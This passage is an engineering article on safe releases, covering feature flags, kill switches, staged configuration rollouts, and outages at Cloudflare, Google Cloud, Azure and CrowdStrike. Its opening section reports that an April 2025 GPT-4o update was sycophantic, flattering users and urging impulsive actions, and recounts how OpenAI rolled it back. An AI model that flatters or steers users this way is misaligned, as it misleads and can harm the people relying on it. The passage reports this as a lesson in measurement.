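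OpenAI had a different problem, because its measurements made the bad version look good. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and the new version was sycophantic: it flattered users, validated their doubts and urged them to act impulsively. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy at that stage and went with the positive results.

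The rollout took place on 24 and 25 April. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. By 27 April the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. The next day it started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

A larger canary would probably not have helped, because people may like a flattering answer when they get it. More ratings of the same kind would only have made OpenAI more confident in the update. OpenAI needed to measure sycophancy directly, and it began adding tests for that after the rollback. It also committed to blocking launches over its testers' concerns even when user trials look good.

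One way to measure quality is to have people or an AI model grade a sample of answers from each group. The bank Nubank uses AI graders to choose which versions of its customer-support agents to try on customers, then starts each new version at 1–5% of traffic. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) reports that versions of one agent that scored better with the graders also tended to get higher satisfaction scores from customers. This is encouraging, but it is based on only 11 versions. Nubank also tracks how often customers get help without a human, because an agent can raise its satisfaction score by handing every difficult case to a person.

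Grading mistakes increase the amount of data a team needs. One of Nubank's graders agreed with human experts 82% of the time. If a grader with that accuracy is equally likely to misjudge good and bad answers, then when the true share of bad answers rises from 5% to 10%, the measured share rises from about 21% to 24%. Detecting that smaller rise takes about 4,500 graded conversations per group, compared with about 700 with perfect grading.

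paddo argues that showing a change to 5% of users for six hours reveals nothing if the problem surfaces only in complaints three weeks later. A team can deal with this by keeping a small control group on the old version for those three weeks and recording which version each complaint is about. It can then compare complaints per thousand users in the two groups. Throughout that time, the old version has to keep working with current data and receive security fixes, so this makes sense mainly for changes that could affect quality in ways the other metrics would miss.

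## Feature flags and kill switches

When canary analysis finds a fault in one function of a new release, a team that put that function behind a feature flag can turn the function off and keep the rest of the release. The flag has to be in the code before the release goes out, because adding it afterwards takes another deployment.

### A flag in the checkout's code

Version 90 of the checkout includes a rewritten payment page. The team keeps the old page in the program and uses a flag to choose between the two:

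```
const useNewPage = await flags.getBooleanValue(
  "new-payment-page", false, { userId, isStaff });

if (useNewPage) {
  return newPaymentPage(request);
}
return oldPaymentPage(request);
```

The first statement looks up the flag by name. If the lookup fails, the program uses the default, `false`. The last part is the evaluation context, which contains facts about this customer that the flag's rules can use. The call follows OpenFeature, an open standard for reading flags, so the team could change suppliers without rewriting it.

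The team stores the rules outside the program, where it can change them without deploying anything. For this flag, they are:

1. If the customer is a member of staff, return `true`.
2. For 5% of customers, chosen by user ID, return `true`.
3. For everyone else, return `false`.

Flagship, a flag service from Cloudflare, checks rules in order and uses the first one that matches. According to Cloudflare's *Percentage rollouts*, a customer who meets a rule's conditions but falls outside its percentage moves on to the next rule. If the new page fails for customers in Canada and the team adds a rule at the bottom of the list to turn it off for them, 5% of those customers will still get the new page because rule 2 applies first.

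To choose the 5%, the software hashes the customer's ID together with the flag's name and converts the result to a number in a fixed range. *How Percentage Rollouts Work*, from LaunchDarkly, another flag supplier, describes this method with a range of 0 to 100,000. As in Vercel's rolling releases, customers whose numbers fall within the current share get the new page and keep it as the share grows. For a given flag, the same ID always gives the same number, so a customer who logs in on a phone and a laptop sees the same page on both.

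Because the flag's name is part of the calculation, each flag exposes a different 5% of customers, and for any two flags only 0.25% of customers are in both groups. If each customer's number were the same for every flag, the same customers would be the first to encounter every new fault.

This method needs a stable ID for each customer. Without one, Flagship picks a group at random at every lookup, so the page may change while a customer is paying. Giving all guests the same ID can be worse, and a sample program in Cloudflare's Flagship guide does this by assigning the ID "anonymous" to any visitor without one. If 40% of the checkout's customers are guests who share one ID, a 5% rollout reaches either 3% or 43% of customers. The team should give each guest's browser its own random ID.

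A flag can also have two defaults. Flagship returns the one in the flag's settings when no rule matches or when someone disables the flag. The other is the `false` in the code. OpenFeature's *Flag Evaluation API* requires every lookup to return the code's default if something goes wrong, instead of crashing the program. This keeps the checkout running but can hide mistakes. Months after the new page has reached everyone, the default in the code may still be `false`, and a server that can't read the flag will send customers to an old page that nobody has tested since. Flagship attaches a reason to each value, as listed in Cloudflare's *Evaluation reasons and error codes*, so the team can set an alarm for lookups that return a default because of an error.

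### How a change to a flag reaches every server

Calling the flag service on every request would add a delay, so some services let each server download the rules and evaluate them in memory. This works for servers that run for days, but not for Cloudflare's Workers platform, where a program may start, answer one request and stop.

Cloudflare's *Introducing Flagship* (2026) describes a different design. When someone changes a flag, Flagship writes the new rules to a Durable Object, a small database that exists in only one place and holds the authoritative copy. The write is atomic, so either the whole change takes effect or none of it does. The database also logs changes. Flagship then copies the rules to Workers KV, a store that Cloudflare replicates across its network. The Cloudflare location that handles a customer's request reads the rules from KV and evaluates them locally.

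If the dashboard where teams edit flags goes down, lookups continue to use the last rules Flagship sent out. Cloudflare's *Concepts* says a flag change can take up to 30 seconds to spread worldwide. If the checkout's original bug were affecting every customer, up to 6,000 more requests would fail in that time, compared with 2,000 during the ten-second blue-green switch described earlier and 60,000 during the rolling update. A flag can therefore be slower than a blue-green switch, but it still works after the team has shut down the old servers.

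### Four kinds of flag

Hodgson (2017) divides flags into four types in *Feature Toggles (aka Feature Flags)*. The table combines his account with the one in arc42's *Feature toggles*.

| Type | Example at the checkout | Typical lifespan | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Hides an unfinished payment page | Days to weeks | Engineers |
| Experiment | Compares two wordings of the "Pay" button | Hours to weeks | Product managers and analysts |
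| Operational | Turns off recommendations under heavy load | Days, or indefinitely for a kill switch | Operations staff |
| Permission | Lets business customers pay by invoice | Years | Product managers |

A flag's type affects how a team should change its value. Hodgson prefers to keep values in source control where possible, so that a change goes through the same tests and stages as code. This works for most release flags but is too slow for operational flags, because the team would have to wait for a deployment during an outage.

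A flag can change type over time. In Hodgson's example, a shop first hides a recommendations panel while building it, then tests whether it increases sales, and finally keeps the flag so that staff can turn the panel off under extreme load. At each step, a different group should take over the flag. If nobody records the change, an engineer removing old release flags may delete one that has become a kill switch.

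### When a flag is better than a rollback

A flag is most useful when one feature fails in a release with many changes, because a rollback would remove the good changes too. The advantage is larger in a mobile app, because the team can't roll back the version on a customer's phone. It has to publish a fixed version, then wait for the app store to approve it and for customers to install it. With a flag, the app can stop using the feature the next time it fetches the flag rules.

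A flag can't help if the app crashes at startup before it reads the flag. Developers can reduce this risk by having the app count failed starts and, after two in a row, start with all new features off. Android returns to its old system partition in a similar way.

Turning off a flag also leaves in place any data that the new function has written, so the team has to keep data compatible between the flag's on and off states as well as between versions.

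Turning off a flag doesn't fix faults in code that the flag doesn't control. Version 90 might include a newer encryption library that both pages use, and turning off the new page won't bring back the old library. *Feature Flag*, an article on Martin Fowler's website, advises putting the condition only at the points where users enter a new feature, since guarding every piece of its code makes the flag hard to maintain. This is sensible, but turning off the flag then stops only new visits. If the new page has already put 500 faulty orders on a queue, other servers will keep processing them unless the team also pauses the queue.

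### Building a kill switch

The team should build a kill switch together with the function it controls, ship both in the same release, and describe the switch in words a tired engineer can understand. Hodgson contrasts the bare name `basic-rec-algo` with a sentence explaining that the setting gives faster but less accurate recommendations. He also suggests a convention in which "off" always means the old behaviour. A flag called `disable-recommendations` breaks this convention because turning it on turns the function off.

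The next decision is each flag's default, the value a server uses when it can't get one from the flag supplier. "Off" is usually safe for a new function, but "on" is usually better for an established one, because otherwise a failure at the supplier will turn off functions that were working. The choice is harder for the checkout's fraud check. If the check breaks while it is on, the checkout may refuse every order, but if it is off, thieves can use stolen cards. The team might choose a third value that accepts only small orders without a check. Servers should also save the last value they received. Otherwise, a server that restarts during an outage may turn a faulty function back on after the team has turned it off.

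A kill switch must not depend on anything that could fail along with the feature it turns off. Hodgson reports that many organisations keep flag values in the application's own database. If a new recommendations panel overloads that database, the servers may be unable to read the flag that would stop the panel.

The flag supplier can fail too. On 20 October 2025, a large AWS outage disrupted flag management and delivery at LaunchDarkly, whose own cascading failures prolonged the recovery. Any customer in the same AWS region might have lost its servers and its switches at the same time. In *Web application unavailable and flag delivery evaluations have elevated failure rate*, about a separate failure, LaunchDarkly warned that some customers might have to restart their applications to reconnect them. But restarting at the wrong moment can make things worse, because a restarted server has to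 open a new connection. *Flag delivery errors in Streaming API* (2026) describes 12 minutes in August 2026 when servers opening new connections had more errors, while existing connections were unaffected. The checkout team needs a second way to set its most important switches, such as a small file in separate storage that every server also reads.

The team should test the "off" setting with real customers before anyone needs it. AWS's list of bad practices includes making a change without testing its reversal. The checkout team can turn the function off for 1% of customers and use the canary analysis described earlier to compare them with a control group. This would reveal a misspelt flag name, which is easy to miss because the lookup returns the code's default. If that default is "on", the function works normally and the mistake shows only when someone tries to turn it off.

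A test at 1% won't show whether the system can handle "off" for everyone. Suppose the switch turns off a cache that answers 80% of the checkout's price lookups. The database would then have to answer five times as many, which might cause a bigger outage than the cache's fault. The team has to calculate the full load from the small test or try the switch on a whole region. One online retailer that Hodgson advised turned off many non-essential functions just before high-demand product launches, so its staff presumably knew those switches worked.

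Finally, the team should measure how long the switch takes to reach the last customer. Flagship can store flag values in customers' browsers for a period that the developer sets. Suppose the bug affects every customer and the stored values expire at an even rate. If the period is an hour, about 360,000 more requests will fail after someone turns the function off, compared with about 30,000 if it is five minutes.

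### Cloudflare's outage of 5 December 2025

Cloudflare (2025) explains how its kill switch caused an outage, even though the company had a written procedure for using the switch and staff had used it successfully in earlier incidents.

That week, researchers had disclosed a serious vulnerability in React, a popular tool for building websites. Cloudflare's firewall holds part of each request to its customers' sites in memory while checking it for attacks. To protect sites that used React, engineers began gradually raising the limit on that memory from 128 kilobytes to one megabyte. During the rollout, they noticed that an internal tool for testing firewall rules couldn't handle the larger size. Since nobody needed the tool at the time, they decided to turn it off.

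They did that through a separate system for global settings, which sends each change to every server within seconds and has no gradual stages.

| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 08:47 | Engineers turned off the testing tool, and websites began to return errors |
| 08:48 | The change had reached the whole network |
| 08:50 | Automated alerts went off and staff declared an incident |
| 09:11 | Engineers reversed the change |
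| 09:12 | The reversal had reached every server and all traffic was normal |

A firewall rule at Cloudflare has a filter, which selects some requests, and an action, such as "block" or "log". The action "execute" runs another set of rules. The testing tool depended on an "execute" rule, and nobody had ever used the kill switch on one. The switch correctly skipped the rule, but because of a bug that had been there for years, later code still tried to collect the rule's results. Those results didn't exist, so the program stopped with an error and the customer's website returned an error page.

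The fault affected customers who used Cloudflare's standard set of firewall rules on the older version of its proxy, the software that passes requests to websites. These customers accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's HTTP traffic. Nearly all their requests failed for about 25 minutes, which is equivalent to losing all of Cloudflare's HTTP traffic for seven minutes.

The reversal took only a minute to spread. Most of the outage occurred during the 21 minutes between declaring the incident and reversing the change. Cloudflare says it identified the problem shortly after the change but does not explain this delay. Even when a switch takes effect in seconds, an outage can still be long if people need 20 minutes to decide or act.

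### Making a switch fast without making it dangerous

A kill switch is useful because it acts everywhere at once, but this also removes the protection of a staged rollout. Turning something off is a change to production, and the change is untested if nobody has turned that thing off before. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) strongly supports kill switches but points out that every reliability feature adds complexity, which can create new kinds of failure.

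One answer is to roll out the switch itself in stages, and Cloudflare later built a system to do this with its control flags. The harm from the delay depends on what is failing at the time. Suppose the new payment page is making 20% of all checkout requests fail, and the team tries the switch on 1% of customers for a minute before using it for everyone. About 12,000 requests fail because of the delay. A switch that broke 28% of requests for 25 minutes, as Cloudflare's did, would make 420,000 fail. The trial is worthwhile if the chance of such a fault is above about 3%, assuming that the trial would reveal it. It probably would, since about 170 of the 600 requests in the trial group would fail.

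A 3% chance of a serious fault seems plausible for a switch that nobody has tried. The risk is probably lower if the team tested the switch last week on the same version, and then it makes sense to apply it everywhere at once. On 5 December, Cloudflare could have taken an hour to turn off the testing tool, because it wasn't harming customers. The simplest rule is to reserve the instant route for functions that are causing harm and to send every other change through the normal stages.

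Gergely argues in *The Pulse* that staged configuration rollouts make little sense for smaller companies because they take a lot of work to build and slow down every deployment. That may be true for a company that would have to stage every file its servers read. The argument is less convincing for flags, since services like Flagship already support percentage rollouts, and the checkout team would only have to set the flag to 1% before setting it to 100%.

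Another answer is more testing, but it would have had to cover every type of rule the switch could turn off, including the rarest. Cloudflare's staff had already used the switch many times on other types of rule, and that wasn't enough.

Cloudflare also points out that a strictly typed language prevents this sort of error. Its newer proxy, written in Rust, handled the same change correctly. But such languages still allow other kinds of bugs. A Rust program was involved in Cloudflare's larger outage less than three weeks earlier, when it stopped on an error that it should have handled.

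A broader protection is to fail open, which means letting traffic through when a non-essential part fails. If the older proxy had ignored the missing results, the websites would have stayed up. However, a firewall that fails open completely can also let attackers through, and that week they had a new vulnerability to exploit. Cloudflare planned to let some customers choose between failing open and failing closed. Failing open was clearly right for the testing tool, because its results had no effect on customers' traffic.

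### Flags that nobody removes

Every flag adds a second path through the program. Ten on-off flags allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and 20 allow more than a million. Hodgson says teams don't need to test them all because most flags don't affect each other. He recommends testing the settings the team expects to use in production, then testing them again with the features it is about to release turned off. Many teams also run some tests with every flag on.

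Those tests can miss a conflict between two flags. With ten flags, six tests are enough to cover all four on/off combinations of every pair. In one test, all the flags are off. In the other five, each flag is on in a different set of three of the tests, and there are exactly ten such sets. Any two flags are then both on in at least one test, and each is on without the other in at least one.

Conflicts among three or more flags can still get through, and a canary may not reveal them either. If three functions are each enabled for 5% of customers, only one customer in 8,000 has all three. At 50% each, one in eight does. A fault that needs all three may therefore appear only late in the rollouts, after each function has passed its early stages. The team should record the flag values with every error so it can see which combination the affected customers had.

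A flag becomes stale when the feature it controls has reached everyone but the code still checks the flag. The old path then gets no traffic and may stop working without anyone noticing. Reusing a stale flag for something new is worse. At Knight Capital, a server still running old code responded to a reused flag with the old behavior.

Hodgson describes several ways to keep the number of flags down. Some teams schedule a flag's removal when they create it, and others limit the total, so adding a new flag means removing an old one first. Some give each flag an expiry date and a "time bomb" that makes a test fail when the date passes. A few even stop the application from starting. That seems unwise, because servers can restart at any time, and a team might roll back to an older image containing a flag that has since expired.

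Removing a flag can also go wrong. If the checkout team deletes `new-payment-page` from the flag service before removing the flag check from the code, the code will use its default of `false` and every customer will get the old page. The team should first remove the condition and the old page from the code, roll out that version in the usual stages, and delete the flag's settings only when it no longer needs to roll back to any version that reads them.

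Teams often put off removing old flags. *Software Development with Feature Toggles* (2019) found that clean-up practices were the least used of those it surveyed. A study of 12 Python projects, summarised in *An Extended Model of Software Configuration* (2022), found that developers removed 75% of flags within 49 weeks. That is long compared with the week or two Hodgson recommends for most release flags, though the projects may also have used other types.

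Tërnava (2026), in *Feature Toggle Dynamics in Large-Scale Systems*, followed the flags in two large open-source projects through their version histories.

| | Kubernetes | GitLab |
|---|---|---|
| Period covered | 8 years 7 months | 5 years 1 month |
| Flags added | 603 | 3,442 |
| Flags removed | 448 | 3,038 |
| Flags active in August 2025 | 155 | 403 |
| Median lifespan | 734 days | 185 days |
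| Active flags older than any that the project had removed | 8 | 25 |

The lifespans differ widely in months, but both are about six release cycles, because GitLab releases monthly and Kubernetes roughly every four months. Tërnava suggests that developers tend to remove flags at release milestones. If so, a team that deploys every day lacks that prompt and needs expiry dates more.

The Kubernetes figures include at least 211 flags that developers had only reformatted or put in alphabetical order, each counted as one removal and one addition. Excluding them, the share of flags removed falls from 74% to about 60%. Tërnava places GitLab's growth of 6.5 flags a month in a "critical" zone, but that average overstates its recent growth. GitLab already had 335 flags by the end of 2020, after moving 222 into its main codebase at once, and its total has since grown by only 68, or little more than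 one a month. Its developers add about 55 flags a month and remove almost as many.

The delivery company DoorDash has a much larger collection of more than 56,000 flags and adds about 2,300 each month. *Automating Feature Flag Cleanup at Scale with Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chandratre and Datar, 2026) reports that 1,659 of them were stale in May 2026. DoorDash estimates that an engineer needs one to two hours to remove a flag by hand, so clearing the backlog that way would take at least 1,659 hours.

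DoorDash built a system of AI agents to remove feature flags. One agent first looks up the flag's live value, because the default in the code may be different and keeping the wrong value would change what customers see. After an engineer confirms the value, a second agent removes the flag and the unused code, runs the tests and proposes the change for review. Of 50 flags, engineers accepted 31 removals as they were and 14 after small revisions. The other five needed substantial help because the agent had missed one or two links in a long chain of code. Each flag cost an average of $4.79 and took just under 14 minutes, so clearing the whole backlog would cost about $8,000 and also require engineers' time for reviews.

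Chandratre and Datar saw no bugs from the 50 removals, but with a sample that small the true rate could still be as high as 6%, or about 100 faulty changes across the backlog. DoorDash counts a flag as stale if the code still refers to it and nobody has changed it for 90 days, unless it is archived or on a list of exceptions. A good kill switch may go unchanged for years, so a team that automates its clean-up using this definition has to put every kill switch on that list.

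## Settings and data that bypass the release process

The setting that triggered Cloudflare's outage on 5 December 2025 reached every server within seconds, although the company released new software in stages. Many companies likewise roll out code over hours or days but push configuration, such as new settings or data files, everywhere at once.

Teams use the faster path for practical reasons. They can't take a day to release a block on a stolen card, and a customer who changes a setting expects it to work within minutes. Engineers also tend to regard data as safer than code, although data determines which parts of the code run, so a new file can trigger a defect that has been on every server for weeks.

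Suppose a program rebuilds the checkout's file of fraud rules every five minutes, and all 20 servers download each new file within a minute. Version 95 of the checkout crashes if the file has more than 1,000 rules. The file has 600 when the team releases that version, so it passes every stage of the rollout. Three weeks later somebody merges two lists, the file grows to 1,200 rules, and every server crashes. If the team needs 40 minutes to restore service, 2.4 million requests fail. The staged rollout gives no protection because no server runs the new code with a large file while the team is watching.

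The security company CrowdStrike had a failure of this kind on 19 July 2024, when it sent new threat-detection data to customers' Windows computers. According to CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024), the installed program expected 20 input fields and the update supplied 21. The program read memory out of bounds and crashed Windows. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* reports that more than 8 million computers were stuck restarting. Ten days after the update, about 99% of the Windows installations were online again, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024).

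### Google Cloud, 12 June 2025

A program called Service Control checks every request to Google Cloud's APIs, partly to confirm that the customer has quota left. Each region runs its own copy with its own database, but Google copies policy data between regions almost instantly because quotas apply worldwide. Google's report on the outage is reproduced in *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status page from Ventrata, a customer whose web checkout was failing on the day of the outage.

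On 29 May, Google added code for extra quota checks to Service Control and rolled it out region by region. Nothing failed, because the faulty part of the code would run only after a certain kind of policy change. That change came at about 10:45 Pacific time on 12 June. It contained blank fields by mistake and reached every region within seconds. The new code had no error handling, so Service Control crashed when it tried to use a value that didn't exist. Each time it restarted, it read the same policy and crashed again.

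Google's engineers started work within two minutes and found the cause within ten. They had a kill switch for the new code (a "red button", in Google's terms), but it wasn't ready to send out until about 25 minutes into the outage and didn't reach every region until minute 40. The smaller regions recovered first. In us-central1, one of the largest, so many copies of Service Control restarted together that they overloaded the database they all read from. Service Control didn't wait longer after each failed attempt or add a random delay, which can prevent such an overload. Engineers had to limit the restarts, and full recovery there took up to 2 hours 40 minutes.

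Google turns feature flags on gradually, starting with its internal projects, and says a flag would therefore have exposed the fault in staging. That would have happened only if someone had also tried a policy with blank fields at that stage. If Google had turned the flag on everywhere before such a policy existed, the policy would still have crashed every region when it arrived. Sending the policy to one region first would have been more reliable, because that region would have failed within seconds, before the others received the policy.

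### Azure Front Door, 29 October 2025

Azure Front Door, a Microsoft service with more than 200 locations, receives internet traffic for customers' websites and for many of Microsoft's own services. Its control plane converts customers' settings into internal files. Its data plane consists of the servers that read those files and handle the traffic.

Unlike Google's policy data, these settings went through a staged rollout. *Azure Front Door* (Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla, 2025) describes how changes passed through a canary and then expanding waves, with checks on errors and delays before each step. The whole rollout took five to ten minutes. If it succeeded, the system saved the new settings as the "last known good" copy for automatic rollbacks.

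Valid customer changes caused the outage, according to a summary of Microsoft's findings in Cambrionix's *Azure Front Door and CDN Global Service Disruption* (2025). Two versions of the control plane had processed the changes, and the combination produced data that the servers couldn't handle properly. Each server loaded the new settings, reported success and only later cleared the old ones from memory, and the defect was in that last step. Every stage therefore looked healthy, the rollout finished, and the bad settings replaced the last known good copy before servers started crashing worldwide.

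The outage began at 15:41 UTC. InfoQ's *Azure Front Door Outage* (2025) reports that Microsoft blocked further changes at 17:30 and started restoring good settings at 17:40. Service returned to normal at 00:05, more than eight hours after the outage began. In a later post, *Azure Front Door*, Tiwari, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) explain that a server can normally restart from a local cache in about an hour. A second defect discarded the cache, so the servers had to rebuild files by converting the settings of hundreds of thousands of customers again, which took about four and a half hours.

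More stages would have helped only if the wait at one stage had been longer than the delay before the crash. Microsoft hasn't published the length of that delay. A feature flag would have made no difference, because customers were using ordinary functions. Microsoft's main fix was to make servers finish all processing before reporting success. The company says such faults now show up within ten seconds at every stage.

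Microsoft's first explanation, quoted by InfoQ, was that a software defect had let the change bypass validation. The December account differs and is probably more accurate, because it is more specific about which step failed. A bypass did cause a smaller outage on 9 October. Microsoft's protection system had blocked some faulty data, but engineers bypassed it while cleaning up by hand, and availability suffered mainly in Europe and Africa.

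### Cloudflare, 18 November 2025

Cloudflare scores each request to its customers' websites by how likely it is to come from a bot. The scoring model reads a "feature file", a list of the traits it uses. A database query rebuilt the file every five minutes, and Cloudflare sent each new file to its whole network.

Cloudflare (2025) traces the outage to a change in database permissions at 11:05 UTC, which let users see details of some underlying tables. The query that built the feature file asked for a table's columns without naming the database, so it also returned the columns of the underlying tables. These duplicates increased the list from about 60 features to more than 200, but the proxy had reserved memory for only 200. Cloudflare's newer proxy had no code to handle the error, and websites began to return error pages at 11:28. The older proxy kept running but gave every request a bot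 score of zero, so customers who blocked bots also blocked real visitors.

Cloudflare was making the permission change gradually, but this didn't limit the harm because every bad file went to the whole network. It also made the fault harder to diagnose. Queries produced bad files when they ran on parts of the database that had the change and good files when they ran on the rest, so the network kept failing and recovering. Engineers suspected an attack, especially because Cloudflare's status page, which runs on other companies' systems, went down too by coincidence.

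By 13:37 the engineers were confident that the file was the cause. They stopped producing new files at 14:24, sent out an old one and restarted the proxy. Most traffic was back by 14:30, three hours after the first errors, and all services were back by 17:06.

Sending each file to a few servers first would almost certainly have prevented the outage, because those servers would have failed immediately. A kill switch for bot scoring could have saved at most about 53 minutes, because engineers would have had no reason to use it before they suspected the file.

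### Finding every path into production

A team first needs a list of everything that can change how its running servers behave. The checkout's list might start like this:

| What changes | Who or what changes it | Time to reach every server | Checks on the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program code | Engineers | Just over a day | Tests, then a canary at each stage |
| Feature flags | Engineers and product managers | 30 seconds | A percentage rollout, if somebody sets one |
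| Fraud rules | A program, every five minutes | One minute | None |
| Tax rates | An outside supplier, every night | Minutes | File format only |
| Database permissions | Database administrators | Immediate | A colleague's review |
| Clean-up jobs | A scheduler | Immediate | Tests of the job's code, but not of each run |

The fraud rules need attention first because they change most often and have no checks. The list should also include indirect paths, since a permission change in a database that no customer used directly led to Cloudflare's bad file.

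Some changes also start on a timer. Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026) describes an outage on 30 September 2026 that began when a temporary pause on operating system updates expired. Many network gateways then restarted within a short period and requested their settings, which overloaded the service that supplied them. An earlier change had already slowed that service. Microsoft is now changing how paused updates resume so that they go out in stages.

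### Checking and versioning the data

Teams often check files that customers upload but trust files from their own programs. After the November outage, Cloudflare decided to treat both kinds with the same suspicion. For the checkout's fraud rules, the program that builds the file could refuse to publish it if:

- a required field is blank or has the wrong type;
- two rules are identical;
- there are more rules than the servers can hold;
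- the number of rules has changed by more than 20% since the last file.

The first check would have stopped Google's policy, and any of the other three would probably have stopped Cloudflare's file. If a large change turns out to be intentional, a person can approve it.

A separate validator can accept a file that the program reading it can't handle. A bug in CrowdStrike's validator let the faulty update through. In a statement quoted in TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* (2024), the company said it had relied on that validator, on tests from months earlier and on the success of previous updates.

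The safest check is to load the file with the same code that production uses. Microsoft does this on every Azure Front Door server with a process it calls the Food Taster, which handles no customer traffic. The rest of the server receives new settings only after the Food Taster has loaded them successfully. In a January 2026 trial, Microsoft deliberately supplied faulty settings. The Food Taster crashed, the system halted the update within about five seconds, and no customer traffic was affected. This method can't catch settings that load correctly but do the wrong thing, such as a fraud rule that refuses every order. It also can't catch defects that appear only under real traffic.

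Like a container image, each file also needs a version number and should never change after publication. The servers should report which version they are using, and the team should record data changes in the same log as code deployments. Otherwise, an engineer who looks for a recent deployment during an outage may find nothing and start to suspect an attack.

Keeping only one good copy is risky because it can be overwritten, as Azure Front Door's snapshot was. The checkout could keep the current file, one from an hour ago and one from yesterday, and mark a file as "good" only after the servers have used it for an hour. Microsoft has made it possible to return to any earlier snapshot with a single click. It also runs some of its critical services on a separate set of Front Door servers whose settings are a day old, so Microsoft has a day to notice a bad change elsewhere before it reaches them.

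### Releasing data in stages

A file that changes every five minutes can still go out in stages, though they must be much shorter than those in the checkout's two-day plan. The team could send it to one server for a minute, to four more for another minute, and then to the other 15. If the file crashes the first server, at most 3,000 requests fail in that minute. If software detects the crash after ten seconds and restores the previous file, about 500 fail, compared with 2.4 million in the earlier example.

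One minute is long enough to catch a crash but not a mistake in the rules. At 5% of traffic, the first server handles about 30 orders in a minute. If the new file refuses one good order in 100, it will most likely refuse no good orders in that minute. To catch this kind of mistake, the team can run the new rules on yesterday's orders before publication and hold the file back if refusals rise sharply.

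Rare requests cause a similar problem. On 27 February 2026, a configuration change to a safety filter disrupted Google's Gemini models for almost two hours, according to Google Cloud (2026). Only certain requests triggered the fault, but they reduced the filter's capacity so much that other customers also got errors. An alarm went off after 17 minutes, and engineers rolled back the change. A short canary stage would have revealed the fault only if it had included some of those requests.

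### What a program should do with bad input

Some bad data will get past these checks, so the programs that read it need a safe response. The three main options are to fail stale (reject the new data and keep using the last good settings), fail open (carry on without the function that needs the data), or fail closed (refuse the request).

Failing stale, where a server rejects a bad file and keeps running on its previous settings, is usually the best choice because those settings were already working. It also avoids a slow recovery, since the server doesn't need to restart. Google turned off the faulty code, while Microsoft and Cloudflare restored earlier settings, but all three then had to wait for programs to restart. At Azure and in Google's us-central1 region, the restarts took longer than finding the fault.

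Data eventually becomes too old to use safely, so each input needs an age limit and a fallback for when no usable copy exists.

| Checkout data | How long to fail stale | After that | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product recommendations | A week | Open: show none | Customers can buy without them |
| Fraud rules | A day | Open for small orders, closed for large ones | Limits both theft and lost sales |
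| Tax rates | Until the next rates take effect | Closed | Correcting thousands of wrong charges is worse than a pause |
| Staff allowed to issue refunds | 15 minutes | Closed | A dismissed employee could still pay out money |

The program should raise an alarm whenever it rejects a file. If it rejects one silently, the checkout may run on old fraud rules until the age limit passes, and then start refusing large orders.

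A newly started server has no last good settings to return to. This matters more with immutable infrastructure, because every deployment and many rollbacks start new servers. The team can include a recent copy of the settings file in the container image or let new servers fetch a good version from a separate store.

The team also has to decide how long a server should keep trying to get new settings. In the Azure outage of 30 September, some restarted gateways couldn't fetch their settings, and their customers lost network connections. The gateways tried for about 30 minutes before switching to copies stored on their own disks, which restored the connections. Failing stale after one minute would have prevented most of the disruption.

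### Cloudflare's repairs

Cloudflare spent more than six months on a programme of repairs called "Code Orange: Fail Small" and finished it in spring 2026. Its central piece is Snapstone, a system that packages a configuration change and releases it gradually, with health checks and automatic rollback. Teams could do this before, but each had to build much of it for itself, and many didn't. Now a team can choose any unit of configuration, such as a data file or a single control flag, and Snapstone releases changes to it gradually by default.

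Cloudflare says that if the November file went out now, the system would detect the failure after it had affected only a small percentage of traffic. That is believable for a fault that crashes servers immediately, but a delayed fault like Azure's could still get through if every stage was shorter than the delay. Cloudflare also says that its internal configuration changes no longer go out instantly "in most cases", so some still do.

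The second repair limits what a bad change can reach. Cloudflare already runs separate copies of Workers for different customer groups and is extending this to many more systems. If one copy reads a bad file and crashes, the copies for other groups keep running.

Cloudflare also turned the lessons from its outages into compulsory coding rules. One bans `.unwrap()` outside tests and build scripts. This Rust shortcut stops the program if an operation has failed, and the newer proxy had used it when it read the oversized file. Another rule requires services to verify that the systems they depend on are in an expected state. AI reviewers check every proposed change against the rules, and a change that seems to break one needs an extra review by a person.

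Cloudflare believes these rules would have stopped the code behind both the November and December outages from being merged. The ban on `.unwrap()` is easy to enforce because a text search can find the call. Deciding whether a service checks its dependencies properly takes judgement, and Cloudflare hasn't published how often its AI reviewers miss a violation.

### An outage caused by the repairs

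Before the programme was finished, part of it caused another outage. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) describes a fault in a service for customers who bring their own internet addresses to Cloudflare. Cloudflare announces to other networks that it will receive traffic for those addresses. If it withdraws the announcement, nobody can reach the customer at those addresses.

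When a customer wanted to remove a block of addresses, Cloudflare's staff had to do it by hand. Manual changes to production are risky, so engineers wrote an automated task that regularly removed blocks marked for deletion. The task queried the address database for blocks with the label `pending_delete` but left the label's value empty. The database ignored the empty value and returned every block. The task then began deleting all of them, along with the settings that connected them to Cloudflare's services.

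The task ran from 17:56 to 18:46 UTC, when an engineer stopped it. By then it had withdrawn about 1,100 of 4,306 blocks, or 22 a minute. At that rate, it would have withdrawn them all in a little over three hours. The damage was limited because the task withdrew the blocks one at a time, which nobody had designed as a safeguard.

Stopping the task didn't restore the blocks. Customers whose settings were intact could announce their addresses again from Cloudflare's dashboard, and about 800 blocks were back by around 20:20. The other 300 or so had lost their settings too, and engineers finished restoring them at 23:03.

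Engineers had tested the steps a customer would follow, but not the task running by itself, and the test data wasn't realistic enough to reveal the fault. Cloudflare also automated the deletions before it had finished building staged rollout and quick restore for this system. It would have been safer to finish those first. A person removing blocks by hand would probably have noticed a list of 4,306 of them, and Cloudflare removed that check before it had a replacement.

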